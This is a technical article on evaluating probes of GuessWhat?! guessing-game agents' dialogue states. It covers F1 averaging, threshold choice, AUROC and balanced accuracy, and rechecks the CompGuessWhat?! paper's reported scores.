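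Leakage can even lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* uses examples that come in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the probe gave the test example the label of its match in the training set, and its accuracy was only 24.4%. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 56%. In the guessing game, near-copies have the same labels, so leakage would raise the score.

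*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends computing the split from a fixed identifier for whatever the examples share, which in the guessing game would be the image number. Each photograph then stays on the same side of the split even if someone adds games later, whereas repeating a random shuffle would move some photographs to the other side.

Splitting by image is enough to test situated attributes such as "white" on new objects. But a probe can still learn abstract attributes through the category, since microwaves, for example, appear in both the training and test photographs. Splitting by category prevents this, because the probe trains without microwaves and must predict "used to heat food" for them from what it learned about ovens and toasters. This works only for attributes that at least one other category shares, and with 80 categories the result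 depends heavily on which ones are held out. Rotating the held-out group, for example five times with 16 categories each, makes the result more stable.

A probe can also score low on a demanding split even when the states contain the information. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained linear probes to find an object's position from a robot controller's states. In scenes with changed lighting, camera angle or layout, the probes typically did worse than always guessing the average position. New probes trained on the changed scenes recovered much of the information, so the states still contained it, but in a form the old probes could not read. If a probe fails on unfamiliar photographs or categories, it is worth training another on some of them before concluding that the attribute is absent.

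Repeating the original experiment takes less work than this list of decisions suggests, because the code released with CompGuessWhat?! includes the stored dialogue states, one file per dialogue, and a settings file for each experiment. A reader can retrain the probes, with class weights or a split by category, without running any of the agents. The project page also hosts a copy of the GuessWhat?! data, which had become unavailable elsewhere.

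## Scoring the probe with F1

To score a trained probe, the researcher chooses a threshold, counts each predicted probability above it as a "yes" and compares the answers with the labels. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is nearly useless for most object attributes because most objects lack them, so a probe that always answers "no" would score well.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

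Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test objects are metal. The probe correctly labels 20 of them as metal (true positives, TP) and misses the other 30 (false negatives, FN). It also wrongly labels 5 non-metal objects as metal (false positives, FP) and correctly labels the remaining 945 as not metal (true negatives). Its accuracy is 96.5%, because 965 of the 1,000 labels are correct. But a probe that labels every object "not metal" is 95% accurate without finding any metal objects. The problem grows with the number of attributes. If an object has five of the 4,085 situated attributes in CompGuessWhat?!, a probe that predicts none of them is 99.9% accurate.

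Precision and recall leave out the true negatives. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are metal, and recall is the share of metal objects that the probe flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 20 / 25 = 0.80

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 20 / 50 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 40 / 75 = 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A probe that correctly flags a single object and no others might have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.51, but F1 is only 0.04. For the probe that always answers "not metal", precision is zero divided by zero. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that the formula written with counts still works and gives an F1 of 0.

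F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. Treating "not metal" as the positive answer instead of "metal" raises F1 from 0.53 to 0.98 on the same predictions. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) warns that F1 may mislead in the same way as accuracy when most examples are positive.

Lipton and colleagues prove that a probe with no information gets its best expected F1 by predicting that every object has the attribute. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is b, the share of objects that have the attribute, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). That is 0.10 for an attribute that 5% of objects have, 0.67 for one that half of them have and 0.95 for one that 90% have. The probe for metal has therefore learned something with an F1 of 0.53, but a probe that scores 0.67 on an attribute shared by half the objects may not have. This is why Oneata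 and colleagues subtract a chance score from F1 before they report it.

### Three ways to average

When there are thousands of attributes, researchers usually report a single average F1 score, which can be computed in three common ways. Suppose four objects are all solid and one is also wooden. The probe predicts "solid" for all four and "wooden" for none.

| Average | Calculation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
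| Per attribute (macro) | 1 for "solid" and 0 for "wooden", averaged | 0.50 |
| Pooled (micro) | 4 true positives, no false positives and 1 false negative, counted together | 0.89 |
| Per object | 1 for each of three objects and 0.67 for the wooden one, averaged | 0.92 |

The wooden object gets 0.67 because the probe's only "yes" for it is right (precision 1) but covers only one of its two attributes (recall 0.5). The predictions are identical in all three rows, so reported scores of 0.92 and 0.50 could come from the same probe.

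Pooling and averaging per object both favour common attributes, which supply most of the true positives. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports an example from tagging Reuters news articles. One version of its method always predicted the common label "earn", which produced a pooled F1 of 41.6 out of 100 but a per-attribute F1 of 10.9. A second version, which predicted "earn" less often, raised the per-attribute F1 to 38.2 and left the pooled F1 almost unchanged.

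Lipton and colleagues argue that the per-attribute average, which authors often choose to treat all attributes equally, favours rare attributes because their F1 has further to rise. They consider two labels, one true of half the examples and the other of a tenth. A probe with no information scores at best 0.67 and 0.18 on them, an average of 0.42. Perfect predictions for the rare label alone would raise the average to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the common label alone.

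The per-attribute average is still the natural choice for studying which attributes an agent encodes, because it is calculated from separate attribute scores that researchers can also publish. They can't tell from a per-object score whether the probe ever correctly identified a wooden object.

The word "macro" can refer to different averages, so it doesn't identify which one a paper used. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) uses it for averages over documents as well as averages over labels. Even when the average is over labels, there are two ways to calculate it. One is to compute F1 for each label and average the results. The other, used in *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning APIs for Image Multi-Label Classification* (2019), is to average precision and recall separately over the labels, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages.

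Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. Suppose a probe rarely flags "wooden", with precision 1 and recall 0.01, and flags "shiny" far too often, with precision 0.01 and recall 1. F1 is about 0.02 for each attribute, so the first formula, which averages the F1 scores, gives 0.02. The second computes F1 from the average precision and average recall, which are both 0.505, so it gives 0.505 even though the probe is bad at both attributes. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the first.

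Software libraries also default to different averages, and a researcher who accepts the default settings may not notice which one they produce. TorchMetrics' *F-1 Score* pools by default, whereas MMPretrain's *MultiLabelMetric* uses the macro average. According to the documentation of the F1 function on Hugging Face, a label missing from the data counts as 0 in a macro average. If 1,000 of the 4,085 situated attributes had no example in the test games, a perfect probe could score at most 0.76.

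### Which average the guessing-game study used

*CompGuessWhat?!* describes its precision, recall and F1 as a "macro-average" and cites Mohammad Sorower's 2010 survey of multi-label learning, but it does not specify whether the average is taken over objects or attributes. The description of the released code lists a separate module for the three measures but does not specify the unit either.

The published numbers show that Suglia and colleagues computed many separate F1 scores and averaged them. If they had pooled the predictions or used the second of the two macro formulas, F1 would equal the harmonic mean of the precision and recall printed beside it. For one agent's abstract attributes, precision is 59.8 and recall is 64.1, which would make F1 61.9, but the table gives 59.9.

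The random baseline is some evidence that Suglia and colleagues averaged over objects rather than attributes. It assigns every attribute a random number between 0 and 1, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags about half of all attributes and should find about half of the true ones. For situated attributes, the table gives 50.6 (in the precision column, but that row's precision and recall appear to be swapped). Suglia and colleagues kept situated attributes with as few as two occurrences, and if 15% of the data is used for testing, an attribute with two occurrences has about a 72% chance of not appearing in the test set. If such missing attributes counted as zeros, an average over attributes would give a recall below 50%, though code that skipped them could also produce 50.6.

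If the scores are averaged over objects, they measure how much of a typical object's description the probe recovers, not the share of attributes that the agent encodes. The probe could fail on hundreds of rare attributes with little effect on the average. Comparisons between a new agent and the 2020 results should use the released scoring code rather than a similarly named library function.

### Moving the threshold

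Suppose the probe for metal flagged its 25 objects at a threshold of 0.75. A lower threshold makes it flag more objects, some of them wrongly:

| Threshold | Objects flagged | Of these, metal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 38 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

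The agent and the probe are the same in every row, and the probe assigns the same probabilities to the 1,000 objects, yet F1 ranges from 0.53 to 0.68.

Lipton and colleagues showed that the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged objects and the number of metal objects. Flagging one more object, which has probability s of being metal, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is larger than the current F1, so the researcher should keep flagging objects until s falls to half of F1. In the example, the best F1 is about 0.68, so the best threshold is about 0.34.

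F1 is at most 1, so the best threshold is at most 0.5. The rule assumes the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 30% of the objects with a probability of 0.3 really are metal. Training with unweighted cross-entropy encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, especially for rare attributes.

Suglia and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and used 0.5 for the final scores. If their probes' probabilities were roughly accurate, all three values were too high for any attribute that the probes could not predict perfectly, and a threshold of about 0.3 would probably have given better scores. This does not make their comparison of agents unfair, since every agent had the same threshold, but it makes the absolute scores a poor measure of how much information the states contain. Oddly, they used 0.75 for early stopping but 0.5 for testing, although the probe that does best at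 0.75 may not do best at 0.5.

A researcher could instead use the validation games to choose a separate threshold for each attribute. This helps when the probe has learned something about every attribute. But if the probe has learned nothing about an attribute, the threshold that gives the best F1 is the one that flags everything. Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they tagged biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. After they tuned the thresholds for the per-attribute average, their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles, and these errors did not show in the overall average.

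Tuned thresholds can also fit noise. Lipton and colleagues find that, for a probe that has learned nothing, tuning may pick a threshold that is far too high if there are fewer than (1 − b) / b² examples, where b is the share of objects with the attribute. With the 8,159 validation games of CompGuessWhat?!, this risk applies to every attribute that fewer than about 1.1% of objects have. Using a single threshold for all attributes, chosen on the validation games, is safer.

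### Measures that need no threshold

If the question is whether the hidden states separate metal objects from others, it makes more sense to score the ranking, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC (area under the ROC curve) does this by comparing pairs of objects, as in the tests for leakage. Average precision also scores the ranking, by taking the precision at each metal object, from the top of the ranking down, and averaging these values.

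Suppose the probe ranks ten objects, and the two metal ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so average precision is 0.75. The probe correctly ranks 14 of the 16 pairs of a metal and a non-metal object, so AUROC is 0.875. If the test set also contains 90 bananas and teddy bears, all ranked at the bottom, average precision remains 0.75 but AUROC rises to 0.99. AUROC rises because the added objects create many easy pairs, even though the probe is no better at telling a metal chair from a plastic one.

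*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, includes a simulation of a rare class in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 0.95 even when most of the objects it flags lack the attribute. But average precision, unlike AUROC, has no fixed chance level. A random ranking scores about b, the fraction of objects that have the attribute, so 0.32 would be a good result for an attribute that 5% of objects have but barely above chance for one that 30% have.

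*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) supports AUROC with a simulation that scores six classifiers on 18 measures while varying how common the positive class is. F scores depended so heavily on that frequency that they could not be used to rank the five trained classifiers, only to show that all five beat guessing. AUROC is better for comparing a probe's results on an attribute such as "white" with its results on a much rarer one, but average precision is better for testing whether a probe can pick out the few objects that have a rare attribute.

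AUROC and average precision are useful for comparing probes trained in different ways. If class weighting raises the predicted probabilities for a rare attribute but doesn't change how the probe ranks the objects, both measures stay the same, while F1 at a threshold of 0.5 may change a lot.

### Balanced accuracy

Studies that need a yes-or-no answer for every object can use balanced accuracy if they don't want the score to depend on how common the attribute is. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of non-metal objects that the probe correctly leaves unflagged. The original probe for metal has a recall of 0.40 and a specificity of 945/950, or 0.995, so its balanced accuracy is 0.70. Always giving the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", scores 0.5.

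Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy on a test set reweighted to make both classes equally common. Balanced accuracy therefore stays the same when the attribute becomes rarer, as long as the probe's error rates within each class don't change. F1, however, depends on how common the attribute is. For example, another probe might find 40 of the 50 metal objects but also flag 95 of the 950 others, giving it an F1 of 0.43. If half the objects were metal and its error rates stayed the same, its F1 would be 0.84.

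This probe has a higher balanced accuracy than the original (0.85 against 0.70) but a lower F1 (0.43 against 0.53). Its 95 false alarms lower balanced accuracy only slightly because they are just a tenth of the non-metal objects, but they lower F1 sharply because they outnumber the correct detections by more than two to one. Balanced accuracy is the better metric here for testing whether the states carry any information about metal, while F1 is better if the goal is a reliable list of the metal objects.

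In the 2024 simulation, balanced accuracy also separated the classifiers poorly as the frequency changed. This need not contradict Opitz's result, which applies when error rates are fixed. With a fixed threshold, an unweighted probe tends to miss a larger share of the positive examples as an attribute gets rarer, so its error rates change. Balanced accuracy therefore works best when the probe is trained with class weights or balanced examples.

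Whichever measure they choose, researchers should publish the precision, recall and number of positive test examples for each attribute. Lipton and colleagues consider precision and recall more informative than F1 alone. Recall, average precision and AUROC are undefined for an attribute with no positive test examples, so readers need to know whether the average across attributes skips it or counts it as zero.

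## The scores of the 2020 guessing-game study

Suglia and colleagues reported a gameplay accuracy and four F1 scores for each agent. Three of the F1 scores are for abstract, situated and location attributes, and the fourth is for a probe that predicts the abstract and situated attributes together. They use the name DeVries-SL for de Vries and colleagues' original design once it has been trained with supervised learning, and DeVries-RL for the same design after reinforcement learning. GDSE-SL and GDSE-CL are Shekhar and colleagues' agent before and after cooperative learning.

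They also scored several baselines. The random baseline gives every attribute a random number. The GloVe baseline averages ready-made word vectors for the words in the dialogue, without using the photograph. The ResNet baseline is a vector for the whole photograph, without the dialogue. The last two baselines use GDSE's text encoder, which processes the dialogue before the agent adds the photograph.

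| Agent or baseline | Gameplay accuracy (%) | Abstract F1 | Situated F1 | Abstract + situated F1 | Location F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8 | 15.1 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| GloVe (words only) | – | 34.6 | 29.7 | 36.4 | 33.6 |
| ResNet (image only) | – | 24.5 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 43.4 |
| GDSE-SL text encoder | – | 57.0 | 45.3 | 57.5 | 46 |
| GDSE-CL text encoder | – | 56.9 | 45.0 | 57.3 | 45 |
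| GDSE-SL | 49.1 | 59.9 | 47.6 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| GDSE-CL | 59.8 | 59.5 | 47.6 | 59.8 | 48.1 |
| DeVries-SL | 41.5 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 48.5 | 42.7 |
| DeVries-RL | 53.5 | 45.2 | 38.9 | 47.2 | 42.5 |

### What the words and the picture contribute

GloVe is a weak baseline for the dialogue because averaging word vectors ignores word order. "Is it a cup? No. Is it a bowl? Yes" has the same average as the version with the answers swapped, so the average doesn't identify which object the players settled on. GloVe still scores 34.6 on abstract attributes, presumably because people looking for a bowl tend to ask about similar things.

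The ResNet vector is the same for every game on a photograph, whichever object is the target, so the probe can only learn what targets in that sort of scene tend to be like. With this vector, the probe scores slightly higher than with GloVe on situated attributes (31.7 against 29.7) and much lower on abstract ones (24.5 against 34.6).

GDSE-SL beats both baselines on all four scores, by 25 points over GloVe on abstract attributes and by 16 over ResNet on situated ones. But its text encoder alone scores nearly as well, reaching 57.0 on abstract attributes compared with 59.9 for the full model. Adding the photograph raises the four scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. If the information about colours and materials in the dialogue state came from the photograph, the gain should be largest for situated attributes, but it is 2.3 points for those and 2.9 for abstract ones.

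The comparison is slightly uneven because the text encoder's output has twice as many numbers as the dialogue state, which gives its probe more input to use. The encoder was also trained as part of an agent that processes images, so its score doesn't show how well a network trained on text alone would do.

The DeVries agents score lower than the text encoder in every column, although they too have access to the photograph. They do no better than the ResNet vector on location (42.7 and 42.5 against 43.4). That is a poor result, because human players often ask where the object is, and the agents read those questions and the answers to them.

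### Checking the headline figures

The abstract of *CompGuessWhat?!* gives two summary figures, an "average F1 of 44.27" for attributes and a "zero-shot best accuracy" of 50.06%. Neither figure matches its description when recalculated from the table.

The mean of DeVries-SL's four F1 scores is (46.8 + 39.1 + 48.5 + 42.7) / 4 = 44.275. The means for the other agents are 43.45 for DeVries-RL, 53.98 for GDSE-SL and 53.75 for GDSE-CL, and the mean over all four agents is 48.86. The 44.27 in the abstract therefore appears to be the score of DeVries-SL, the agent that wins least often. The body of the paper describes 44.27 as the average performance of the best model, but that model's mean is 53.98, almost ten points higher.

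The second score is for games about objects outside the 80 categories the agents trained on, such as crocodiles. Suglia and colleagues built these games from nocaps, a separate collection of photographs. They made 19,179 "near-domain" games from photographs with at least one object from a familiar category, and 18,672 "out-of-domain" games from photographs with none. DeVries-RL had the highest accuracy on both sets, with 43.9% on near-domain games and 38.7% on out-of-domain games.

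The 50.06% is GDSE-CL's GROLLA score, which combines all the tests, and the paper's conclusion labels it correctly. GROLLA appears to be the mean of three numbers: gameplay accuracy, the average of the four F1 scores, and the average of the two accuracies on unfamiliar objects. GDSE-CL's accuracies on unfamiliar objects were 43.4% and 29.8%, which average 36.6%. Its GROLLA score would then be (59.8 + 53.75 + 36.6) / 3 = 50.05, which matches the reported score apart from rounding.

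The 2020 table gives DeVries-RL a location score of 42.5, but the comparison table in *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations* (Suglia, Bisk and colleagues, 2021) gives 43.5. Both tables give the agent a GROLLA score of 46.2. The formula produces 46.17 from a location score of 43.5 and 46.08 from 42.5, so 43.5 is probably correct. That would put DeVries-RL level with the ResNet baseline rather than just below it.

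### The random baseline and the number of attributes

The random baseline's location score is 2.8 in the main table of the 2020 paper and 27.5 in the appendix. If each object has one of the five locations and the baseline flags each location with probability 0.5, the expected F1 is about 27. The appendix is probably right, and 2.8 looks like 27.5 with the decimal point in the wrong place. The error carried over into the random baseline's GROLLA score, which would be 15.4 rather than 13.3 with the appendix's value.

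The agents' location scores of 42.5 to 48.3 are at least 15 times the printed baseline but less than twice the corrected one. A probe that flagged all five locations for every object would score 33.3, about the same as GloVe. Always naming the most common location might do better. If 43% of the targets were in the centre, for example, a probe that always answered "centre" would match the DeVries agents. Suglia and colleagues did not include that baseline.

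The appendix appears to have the random baseline's precision and recall in each other's columns. The precision of random guesses should equal the share of attributes that are true of the object, so it also gives an estimate of how many attributes an object has. With the columns swapped back, a typical object would have about 325 of the 1,997 abstract attributes and about four of the 4,085 situated ones.

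These counts are inferred from a row with other irregularities. With 325 abstract attributes per object, random guessing should score an F1 of about 25, while the printed 15.1 would fit about 180 attributes. Similarly, the printed score for situated attributes would fit about two attributes per object better than four. Either way, an object has dozens of abstract attributes for every situated one.

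The combined column therefore mostly reflects the abstract attributes. GDSE-SL scores 59.9 on abstract attributes, 47.6 on situated ones, and 60.1 on the two kinds together. For all four agents, the abstract and combined scores are within two points of each other. An average over the four columns in effect counts abstract attributes twice, and leaving out the combined column lowers GDSE-SL's average from 54.0 to 51.9.

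Each object has only a few situated labels. If it has four, and the probe finds two of them but also predicts two wrong ones, F1 is 0.5, slightly above GDSE's average.

### How Suglia and colleagues read the results

Suglia and colleagues expected better players to score higher on attributes. They concluded that the results only partly supported this expectation, because an average of 44.27 is far from the ceiling. The correct average for the best agent, 53.98, is also far from 100, so their conclusion still holds. However, 100 is not a realistic ceiling when many true attributes are missing from the labels.

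They also wrote that the two agents with the highest accuracy were GDSE-CL and GDSE-SL, which encoded attributes better than the word and image baselines. In the table, however, DeVries-RL has the second-highest accuracy, at 53.5% against GDSE-SL's 49.1%, though its average attribute score is 10.5 points lower. Gameplay accuracy and average F1 correlate at 0.47 across the four agents, but this means little with so few agents from only two designs. Within each design, the version that won more games had a slightly lower average attribute score.

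The researchers suggested that GDSE outscores the DeVries agents because learning to ask and to guess together produces richer states. The table is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the designs differ in other ways. GDSE gets its image features from ResNet, and the DeVries agents get theirs from an older network, VGGNet. The DeVries vectors also come from the question generator, which never had to pick out an object. A fairer test would train GDSE on one task at a time and probe each version.

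The study's best-supported claim is that the text does the "heavy lifting", since the text encoder scores close to the full dialogue state on every kind of attribute. The study is also right that it is unclear how much visual information the state retains.

The researchers also concluded from the low location scores that VGGNet and ResNet features can't recover fine details about objects, but the scores fit two other explanations. A vector for the whole photograph has no marker for the target, so the agent may fail to connect the dialogue to the right part of the picture. The Guesser also doesn't need the picture to find positions, since it receives each candidate's bounding box separately.

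The abstract goes further than the body of the paper in claiming that the agents' representations "are not expressive enough to encode object attributes". This is too strong for abstract attributes. The probe's F1 is 59.9, against 15.1 for random guessing, so it recovers a good part of the description, though it may do so only by recognising the category. The claim is better supported for situated attributes and location, where the scores are lower and the picture adds little to the words.

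### Later results on the same benchmark

These agents date from 2020 or earlier and process dialogue with LSTM networks, which most current systems have replaced with Transformers. Two later studies applied the same attribute test to newer designs.

In *Imagining Grounded Conceptual Representations*, Suglia, Vergari and colleagues replaced GDSE's category embeddings with vectors computed from the part of the photograph inside each object's box. During training, a second network reconstructs the object's image features from this vector, and the reconstruction must be closer to that object's features than to those of an object from another category in the same scene. The agent needs category labels for this training but not to play the game, so a red apple and a green apple no longer have to share a vector.

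Suglia, Bisk and colleagues took VLP, a Transformer pretrained on captioned images, and trained it on human games (VLP-SL). They then improved it by having it play, a procedure they call SPIEL. In each round, the agent plays new combinations of image and target, and the researchers discard duplicate games and games with repeated questions. The agent then uses its own games, won or lost, to learn to guess, and continues to use human games to learn to ask questions. SPIEL-gs learns to ask only from successful human games, while SPIEL-gm also uses failed ones.

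| Agent | Gameplay accuracy (%) | Abstract F1 | Situated F1 | Abstract + situated F1 | Location F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDSE-SL with image-based vectors | about 44* | 56.2 | 47.4 | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| GDSE-CL with image-based vectors | about 52* | 57.6 | 47.6 | 58.3 | 50.4 |
| VLP-SL | 59.5 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 49.3 |
| SPIEL-gs | 64.1 | 61.3 | 49.6 | 61.6 | 51.1 |
| SPIEL-gm | 64.6 | 60.8 | 48.3 | 59.5 | 51.0 |

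\* Calculated from the GROLLA score.

The attribute scores changed little. SPIEL-gs has the highest average, 55.9, which is 1.9 points above GDSE-SL. But the agents became much better at games about unfamiliar objects, with out-of-domain accuracy rising from 29.8% for GDSE-CL to 47.0% with image-based vectors and 52.9% for SPIEL-gm. Suglia, Bisk and colleagues report that on successful human dialogues, the kind that the probes use, SPIEL-gs picks the right object 71.8% of the time, compared with 63.0% for GDSE-SL.

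The image-based vectors raised GDSE-SL's location score by 3.4 points and lowered its abstract score by 3.7. Suglia, Vergari and colleagues note that they changed only the candidates' vectors, which affect the dialogue state indirectly, through the dot product that scores each candidate. The gain in location is therefore some evidence that the vectors the Guesser compares with the state influence what the state encodes.

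The 2021 abstract reports a 7.79-point increase in accuracy on the benchmark, but this matches the difference in GROLLA scores between SPIEL-gm and GDSE-CL. The difference in gameplay accuracy is 4.8 points. Some of that may come from better answers rather than better questions or guesses, since the new Oracle is right 82.2% of the time and the old one 78.5%.

Suglia, Bisk and colleagues also tested object knowledge without a probe, by training the same networks to answer questions about pictures. On questions about what objects are for, accuracy was 31.0% without guessing-game training, 42.1% for VLP-SL and 36.3% for SPIEL-gs. They link the good results on these questions to better encoding of abstract attributes. But self-play raised the abstract F1 from 59.2 to 61.3 while accuracy fell. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 171 such questions, which would make the drop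 about ten answers, and it may be due to chance.

More recent work on the game has focused on winning. In *Divide-and-Conquer*, the agent gets a reward for questions that split the remaining candidates in half. With at most five questions, it finds the target in 65.99% of games on new images. GPT-4-vision-preview, an OpenAI model from 2023, succeeded in 48.14% of games when it played all three roles, and 51.33% when its instructions included the halving strategy. The study measures success, repeated questions and how quickly the agents narrow down the candidates, but not whether their hidden states encode object attributes.

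## Why attribute scores can be low when the agent does its task well

GDSE-CL, the best player in the 2020 study, played well only in comparison with the other three agents. It won 59.8% of its games, while random guessing would win about 16% and people win about 90%. Its win rate was therefore about 59% of the way from guessing to human play.

The human success rate depends on whether unfinished games are counted. De Vries and colleagues report that people won 84.6% of all games, lost 8.4% and left 7.0% unfinished, so they won 91% of the games they finished. Other agents were already doing better than GDSE-CL in 2020. *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* reports a success rate of 83.3% for its Guesser, compared with 84.4% for people.

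According to Belinkov, researchers usually take a low probe score to mean that the property is absent from the hidden state, or present in a form that the network can't use. In the guessing game, there are good reasons to expect some attributes to be absent. The labels and the scoring also have faults that would lower F1 even if the dialogue state contained every attribute.

### How little information a win requires

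Random guessing succeeds 15.8% of the time, which corresponds to about six equally likely candidates. Picking out one of them takes log₂(1/0.158) = 2.7 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question that splits the possibilities in half. Three such questions can single out any of eight objects, and a picture with twenty objects requires only 4.3 bits. With six candidates, an agent can win 59.8% of the time even if its dialogue state contains only about 0.7 bits about which one is the target.

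The attributes contain more information than the agent needs to win most of its games. If the category fully determines the abstract attributes, all 1,997 together contain at most log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits, because there are only 80 possible rows, one for each category. The situated attributes could contain much more. If every set of four attributes out of 4,085 were equally likely, each set would contain 43 bits, but the true figure is lower because some attributes are common and many occur together. An agent can therefore win most of its games with a state that lacks nearly everything the probe tests for.

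In extreme cases, agents that invent their own signals can succeed without encoding the attributes of objects. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) examined a game in which two agents communicate about pictures. The agents succeeded because their internal vectors for the pictures matched each other almost perfectly, but the vectors did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that this happens because agents can win such games with something like a hash code, a short fingerprint computed from low-level image content and perhaps even from single pixels. In that paper's game, the receiver chooses among 128 images, so a seven-bit fingerprint would be enough.

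GuessWhat?! agents have less freedom, since they learn to ask human-like questions and the Oracle answers only "yes", "no" or "N/A". But the 512 numbers in the dialogue state can take any form that gives the target a higher score than the other candidate objects.

### What the category labels do for the Guesser

The Guesser receives the true category of every candidate. Suglia, Vergari and colleagues measured how much GDSE-SL depends on this by changing the candidates' vectors and testing it on successful human dialogues:

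| Information about each candidate's category | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| True category | 62.96 |
| Category predicted from the picture | 51.00 |
| None | 46.01 |
| Vector computed from the picture ("imagination") | 58.90 |

Random guessing scores 17.1% on this test. A classifier predicted each object's category from the part of the photograph inside the object's box, and it was right for 65% of objects.

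GDSE-SL scores 17 points lower without the labels. To benefit from them, the model only has to produce a dialogue state that matches the embedding for "vase" after the players have agreed that the target is a vase. The words of the dialogue are enough for that, so this part of the task doesn't require the network to encode what the vase looks like. ParallelAttention, another Guesser in the same comparison, depends less on the labels and fell only from 63.4% to 59.7% without them.

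Because of the labels, the agent may also encode the attributes in a part that the probe doesn't test. The category embedding for "microwave" might itself encode that a microwave is metal and heats food. Likewise, a low location score doesn't mean that the whole system lacks the object's position, since the Guesser receives every candidate's bounding box. VLP, a later agent used by Suglia, Bisk and colleagues, gets even more information about the candidates, because each object comes with probabilities for the Visual Genome object classes. Probing the candidates' vectors would show which attributes they contain, but *CompGuessWhat?!* reports probes only on representations of the dialogue or the whole scene.

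### Attributes that rarely come up

The text encoder alone scores nearly as high as the full dialogue state, so most of what the probe recovers seems to come from the words, and people's questions rarely mention some attributes. Shekhar and colleagues sorted the questions by keyword and found that 40% of human questions concern location and 15.5% colour, but only 1.38% size, 0.89% texture and 0.30% shape. At 5.2 questions per game, that is about four colour questions in every five games, one texture question in every 22 and one shape question in every 64.

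*CompGuessWhat?!* aims to test whether the state encodes the attributes "specified during the dialogue", but its labels cover all the target's listed attributes, whether or not the players mentioned them. Scoring mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately would show whether a low score arises because the state doesn't retain what the players said or because it doesn't add what only the photograph shows.

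In the agents' own games, colour is even less useful. The standard Oracle receives the question, the target's category and its box, but no image. De Vries and colleagues chose this design because it made the fewest errors. When the Oracle is asked whether a car is red, it can only rely on what it has learned about cars and similar questions. Its answers about colour are therefore unreliable, and the Guesser has no candidate colours to compare them with.

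An agent trained only to win would probably stop asking about colour, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning nearly did. In the analysis by Shekhar and colleagues, 0.12% of its questions were about colour and 74.8% were about location. It repeated a question word for word in 96% of its games. In one game about a doughnut, it used five of its eight questions to ask whether the target was at the top, and it lost. GDSE-CL found the same doughnut after asking about pink and chocolate icing, among other things. Yet the two agents' overall success rates differed by only about two percentage points. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the agent may ask about location so often because the Guesser and the Oracle receive position and category information directly.

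### Better play without better attribute scores

Cooperative learning raised GDSE's accuracy by 10.7 points but lowered its abstract F1 by 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the DeVries agent's accuracy by 12 points but lowered its abstract F1 by 1.6. If attributes helped the agents win, one might expect attribute scores to rise with accuracy.

Suglia and colleagues believe that both procedures improve performance on the final goal "while sacrificing the expressiveness of the representations". For GDSE, "sacrificing" overstates a loss of 0.4 points, especially since the table gives only one score per agent and no margin of error. A simpler explanation is that neither procedure rewards the agent for encoding attributes that don't help it win.

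These probes may also fail to detect the improvement. They use states from human dialogues, so they don't measure whether an agent has learned to ask better questions. This matters most for the DeVries agent, because reinforcement learning changed only its question generator. Practice can still raise attribute scores slightly, as self-play did for VLP.

### The "imagination" experiment

If the category labels give the agent too little reason to learn from pictures, replacing them should help. Suglia, Vergari and colleagues did this with their image-based vectors, which come from what they call an imagination module. A small two-layer network turns each candidate's image features vᵢ into 512 numbers, and a second network tries to reconstruct the features from them. With rᵢ for the reconstruction and vⱼ for the features of a randomly chosen object of another category in the same picture, the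 main part of the loss is:

L = max(0, 1 − d(vⱼ, rᵢ) + d(vᵢ, rᵢ))

Here d is the mean squared difference. Suppose the object is an apple beside a bowl, and d is 0.3 between the reconstruction and the apple's features and 1.1 between the reconstruction and the bowl's. The loss is then 1 − 1.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. It reaches zero when the reconstruction is closer to the apple than to the bowl by at least 1. Two smaller terms keep the vector and the second network's weights from growing too large.

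The comparison object always belongs to another category, so the loss does not directly reward the module for distinguishing a red apple from a green one. A reconstruction of a typical apple might be enough to achieve a low loss.

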